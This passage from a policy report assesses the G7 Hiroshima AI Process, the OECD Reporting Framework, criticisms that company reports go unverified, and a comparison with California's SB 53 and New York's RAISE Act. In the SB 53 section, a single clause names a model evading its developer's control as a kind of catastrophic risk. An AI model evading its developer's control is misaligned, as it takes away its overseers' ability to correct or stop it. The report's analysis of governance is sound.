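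By 19 November 2026, the OECD had listed 35 reports from that year, 31 of them dated 2 October. Sixteen came from organizations that had also reported in the first round, including Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and, apparently, Google, whose name is missing from its entry. The other 19 came from new organizations, including the Canadian developer Cohere and RATP, which runs much of Paris's public transport. France, which held the G7 presidency that year, went from no reports to ten, more than any other country. Britain and Italy still had none.

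Nine first-round participants, including SoftBank and Amazon, had not filed again. Amazon's only report dates from 31 October 2025, so the company has missed the annual deadline. Amazon and Mistral AI were among the more than 50 organizations that had pledged by the May launch to report under the new version. Only about 20 of those organizations had a 2026 report on the list by 19 November. In its next review, the OECD plans to analyze the reports it received by 1 September.

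## How effective the process has been, and where it falls short

Habuka and Socol de la Osa made the fullest case for the Hiroshima AI Process in May 2024 and published an updated version as a journal article in February 2025. Much of their case depended on laws that G7 members were then drafting, and most of those drafts have since passed, failed or been revised.

### The Code as a common reference

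In their CSIS report, Habuka and Socol de la Osa argue that the G7 is well placed to connect different countries' AI rules. Its members already took part in the other main international efforts, including the AI Safety Summit, the UN's AI advisory body and the Council of Europe's treaty on AI and human rights. They also accounted for about 26.4 percent of world GDP in 2023.

The Code could help because soft law can directly influence corporate governance, contracts and liability. Habuka and Socol de la Osa (2025), in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, make this point a little more cautiously than they did in 2024, writing that such documents "can" have significant practical influence. They give no example of a contract or judgment that has relied on the Code. They also write that a stable text helps companies plan while the law is changing.

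The other way is through legislation, which could refer to the Code by name, adopt the same content or align particular provisions with it. These options would affect companies quite differently. Suppose Canada and the EU both required developers to test their models for security flaws. If both laws recognized testing done under action 1 of the Code, a developer could test once and show both regulators the same results. But if the laws only used similar language, each regulator could still demand its own test.

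Habuka and Socol de la Osa found that the Code was highly interoperable with the members' own frameworks. But outside the EU, the documents they considered closest to the Code were mostly voluntary: a Canadian code for generative AI, Japan's AI Guidelines for Business, British guidance on frontier AI safety, and the commitments American companies made to the White House. Their comparison therefore shows that the G7 governments were recommending similar things, but not that any regulator would accept work done to satisfy another.

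### What became of the 2024 measures

Canada seemed to offer one of the clearest opportunities to turn the Code's principles into enforceable rules. Habuka and Socol de la Osa thought this could happen through its proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which would have set binding requirements for "high-impact" systems. The bill died in January 2025, when the prime minister prorogued Parliament. The journal article, published five weeks later, still describes it as in progress.

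In the United States, they relied on President Biden's executive order on AI, the risk framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and many draft bills. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, in January 2025. In his October 2025 CSIS report, Habuka writes that the administration's AI Action Plan made technological dominance a national security goal and called for removing references to diversity and climate change from the NIST framework. He contrasts this with the approach of Japan, which accepts that countries will keep different values and tries to make their rules work together.

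Events in the EU came closest to what they had hoped for. The AI Act provided for codes of practice, and the EU published one for general-purpose AI models in July 2025. In June 2026, the French AI safety organization CeSIA compared the European rules with version 2.0 of the Reporting Framework. Charbel-Raphaël Ségerie and Jonathan Salter report in the OECD's *Bridging frameworks* (September 2026) that 80 percent of the framework's questions address topics that the EU rules also cover. Of those, 58 percent align strongly or partially with the EU rules, which is a little under half of all the questions.

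This overlap is useful, but the saving they describe is for companies that have already done the European work and can reuse their evidence in a Hiroshima report. The 2024 argument also depended on the reverse, that work under the Code would reduce what regulators require of a company, but the OECD says its reports have no such effect. The overlap also doesn't show that the Code shaped the European rules, since the drafters of both were responding to the same risks.

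Japan has made the most direct use of the process, though less strictly than seemed likely in 2024. In February of that year, the governing party proposed requiring developers of powerful models to take seven measures, including outside checks for vulnerabilities. But the AI Promotion Act of May 2025 gives businesses only nonbinding "duties to endeavor". Habuka and Socol de la Osa thought Britain might draw on the Code for future rules, but it still has no general AI law.

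By October 2025, Habuka had concluded that the global trend had shifted from regulation toward competitiveness. This shift makes a voluntary code more important, because some countries have little else. But companies that adopt the Code to prepare for binding rules have less reason to follow it if they no longer expect them.

### The proposals for a second version

Habuka and Socol de la Osa propose a more detailed "Hiroshima Code of Conduct 2.0". The Code has apparently not been revised, and what progress there has been came mainly through the OECD's Reporting Framework.

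| Subject | What they proposed | Position by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | A glossary, or a method for deciding which systems count as advanced | The OECD distinguishes developers from deployers; the Code still has no cutoff |
| Types of risk | A list of typical risks, such as deepfakes and job losses, with case studies and categories based on potential harm | The Code's seven risk areas have not changed |
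| Risk management | Standard policies for particular uses, drawing on international standards or the NIST framework | The OECD has aligned its form with several risk management systems, without setting standard policies |
| Data and security | Standard policies on obtaining, storing and protecting data | Companies describe their own policies |
| AI-generated content | A list of reliable authentication methods or a common label, with safeguards for privacy | Companies describe their own methods |
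| Transparency reports | A standard format | A common form for company practices, but no standard report for each model |
| Incidents | A clear format for sharing information about failures | Companies describe how they share information; the Code sets no format |
| Rights and democracy | More guidance on free expression, explanations of AI decisions and remedies | No change to the Code |
| Government use | Limits on public bodies, including a legal basis and oversight | No change to the Code |
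| Certification | Registration and certification of high-risk advanced systems | The OECD does not certify participants |
| Oversight | Guidance on when human judgment should take priority | Version 2.0 covers controls on AI agents, but the Code has no such guidance |
| Audits | A common process for repeated audits | OECD staff check that reports are complete, not that they are accurate |
| Redress | Appeals, inexpensive dispute resolution and possibly a shift in the burden of proof | No change to the Code |
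| Shared responsibility | Extending the Code to deployers and users, and deciding how to divide liability | Deployers can report on their own role; liability remains open |

The OECD has made much more progress on the proposals that help companies describe their own practices than on those that would let outsiders test a company's claims or help people it has harmed. It could hardly have done otherwise, because it has no power to compel anyone, and shifting the burden of proof would take national legislation in any case. The EU withdrew one candidate for such legislation, its proposed AI Liability Directive, in 2025.

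The OECD has arguably moved away from what they wanted on vocabulary. Bogen and colleagues report that, for the Reporting Framework, it defines advanced AI systems as machine-based systems that infer from their inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. This definition is so broad that it could include a spam filter. The breadth makes it easier for more organizations to take part, but doesn't help anyone decide which models deserve the most scrutiny.

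### The case for a "third way"

In *Japan's Hiroshima AI Process*, Ema, Kudo and colleagues (2026) present the process as an alternative to both binding European law and the market-driven American approach. They argue that its legitimacy comes from inclusive participation in making and running it, and from effective reporting. They think other democracies that are not great powers could use a similar approach, because it doesn't depend on a huge market or a dominant technology industry. Yoichi Iida, one of the four authors, chairs the Friends Group, so this is partly an insider's account.

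The CSIS analysis is strongest on participation. It's hard to imagine 66 countries and regions agreeing to apply the EU's AI Act, and a country can join the Friends Group without first building a regulator. Its claim that reporting is effective is harder to accept, because so far it rests on companies' unverified accounts of themselves.

Habuka suggests that the Hiroshima reports might gain more practical importance in Japan because officials "could potentially" use them when investigating advanced models. The AI Promotion Act tells the government to study developments in AI, analyze cases in which its misuse has infringed people's rights, and consider countermeasures. The government can then advise businesses or revise its guidelines and laws. If officials did use the reports, they might follow up on a vague answer, but the Act doesn't let them penalize a company for ignoring the government's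 advice.

Some participants also see a commercial benefit. In the OECD's *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage*, the business software company Salesforce argues that the framework reduces fragmentation in AI governance. The claim is plausible for a company whose customers ask about risk controls before they buy, but it is a participant's own view.

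### The main criticisms

The most detailed outside assessment is the January 2026 study by Bogen and colleagues. They read the company reports, surveyed people who work on AI, and interviewed some of those involved. They criticize the framework but regard it as potentially an important advance. The 110 survey responses came through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack, and aren't a representative sample. Google, Microsoft and Amazon donate to Brookings, one of the two organizations behind the study, and one of the authors had moved to Amazon Web Services by the time the study appeared.

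**Companies choose whether to take part.** Those with something to hide can stay out, and those that report may have motives beyond transparency. Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi (2025), in *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework*, list influencing regulation among the typical motives for addressing reports to governments. Defenders can reply that a voluntary scheme attracts small firms and firms in countries without disclosure laws. Bogen and colleagues suggest that governments and large customers could favor companies with meaningful reports when awarding contracts or funding. This would put some pressure on companies that have stayed out, without legislation.

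**Nobody verifies the answers.** Bogen and colleagues found that most organizations did not clearly separate practices already in use from those they were planning or testing. Companies described red-teaming programs but rarely gave error rates or benchmark results. This was partly because many questions on the original form were of the type "does your organization do this?" A demanding audit could drive away smaller participants. As a compromise, Bogen and colleagues recommend that companies disclose which parts of a report an outsider has audited, who did the audit and what they found. The University of Tokyo's *Transparency and Integrity in HAIP Reporting Framework* (2025) proposes a supporting role for national AI safety institutes. The changes the OECD announced for version 2.0 do not include independent checks.

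**The reports are hard to compare.** Of the first 24 organizations, eight wrote mainly as developers, six wrote mainly as deployers, and the rest took a mixed or different approach. About a third relied heavily on links to other documents. Bogen and colleagues point out that the difficulty of comparison reduces the reward for good practice, because a careful company gains little reputation if readers can't tell it from a careless one. Companies with weaker practices also have a reason to resist closer comparison.

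The OECD has done more to answer this criticism than any other. According to its *Inside AI risk management* (November 2026), several questions in version 2.0 combine tick-box answers with written explanations, so readers can count how many organizations report a practice and see how each one describes it. The change should make the 2026 reports easier to compare with one another, but it makes them harder to compare with the 2025 reports. It also does not make the answers more reliable if nobody checks them.

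**China is absent.** This is a problem for Friends Group countries whose businesses use the freely downloadable models of DeepSeek and other Chinese developers. Habuka and Socol de la Osa treat the G7's democratic membership as a strength, and including China does not guarantee its support. China signed the Bletchley Declaration, but at the Seoul summit in May 2024 it took part in the discussions and then declined to sign the ministerial statement. China also has its own binding rules for generative AI, but they do not solve the problem for these countries.

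**The G7 has lost interest in frontier risks.** On 23 June 2025, six days after the G7 summit in Kananaskis, Canada, two RAND Europe analysts complained that its agenda had mostly left out the governance of the most advanced AI systems (Shamir and Khullar, 2025, *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance*). The leaders' statement on AI was about prosperity, and its main initiatives were meant to speed up AI adoption by governments and smaller businesses. Shamir and Khullar wanted the G7 to work together on testing dangerous capabilities, share intelligence about AI-enabled attacks and build on the Code to coordinate company disclosures.

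The G7 did continue the process. CAIDP notes that in the summit's plan for AI adoption, the G7 promised to use the process's results "to foster trust". In December 2025, G7 ministers asked the OECD to make the company reports easier to understand, and version 2.0 followed under France's presidency. But these later steps mostly support Shamir and Khullar's point about priorities, because the G7 leaders began with worries about a powerful new technology, and the process now serves largely to reassure businesses that they can adopt it.

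### Comparison with California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, imposes legally binding versions of some of these commitments. It applies to developers that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations, with the heaviest duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report that includes a summary of their assessment of those risks.

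The law also defines catastrophic risk much more precisely than the G7 defines "unreasonable" risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model helping someone make biological weapons or evading its developer's control. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law protects whistleblowers, and the state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

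New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers's *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The Code has no such deadlines, thresholds or fines. A large developer can decline to report to the OECD, but it can't opt out of the state laws if its models meet the threshold.

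The Code is broader in other ways. It covers bias, privacy, copyright, watermarks and research on social problems, most of which fall outside these two laws. It also reaches small companies and companies that don't operate in either state.

A single report could not meet both sets of requirements, because California requires a document for each major release and prompt notice of incidents, while the OECD asks for an annual account of an organization's practices. But a developer could use the same evidence for both, for example by copying the account of risk thresholds from its California framework into its Hiroshima report. Readers would then have some reason to trust that account, because California's SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The prohibition doesn't appear to be limited to documents filed in California, so it may also cover what a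 developer tells the OECD. If so, the state law could supply some of the enforcement that the G7 left out, at least for a few companies and the most serious risks.

### Disclosure and safer conduct

There is good evidence that the process has led organizations to publish information in a common place under common headings. It is less clear how much of that information is new. Bogen and colleagues found that smaller organizations tended to answer directly, while large firms with extensive public documentation often linked to what they had already published. The process may therefore have added least to public knowledge about the companies with the most powerful models.

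The evidence that companies behave more safely is much weaker. Participants say the reporting improved coordination between departments, and Bogen and colleagues also describe it as a way to find gaps in internal governance. Both could plausibly prevent accidents. But these accounts come mainly from organizations that chose to take part, and nobody has compared their safety records with those of similar companies that did not.

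The 2026 answers on AI agents illustrate how much readers can learn from the reports. In the OECD's *Governing agentic AI* (December 2026), Lucia Russo and Eunseo Dana Choi found that 26 of 31 reporting organizations build or deploy agents. Of those 26, 20 described specific practices for identifying the risks. Only eight, including a firm with fewer than ten employees, described assessing the model together with the rest of the system, including the tools an agent can use and the data it can reach.

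A customer could reasonably use this information to ask the other 18 why they didn't mention such assessments, though some may carry them out without having said so. Readers can't tell from the figures whether the eight have fewer accidents, or whether any of them adopted the practice because of the Code. To find out, researchers would need companies to identify changes they made because of the process, outsiders to confirm those changes, and records of incidents before and after. The OECD's next analytical report, which will cover submissions up to 15 January 2027, could at least compare two years of answers from the organizations that have reported twice.
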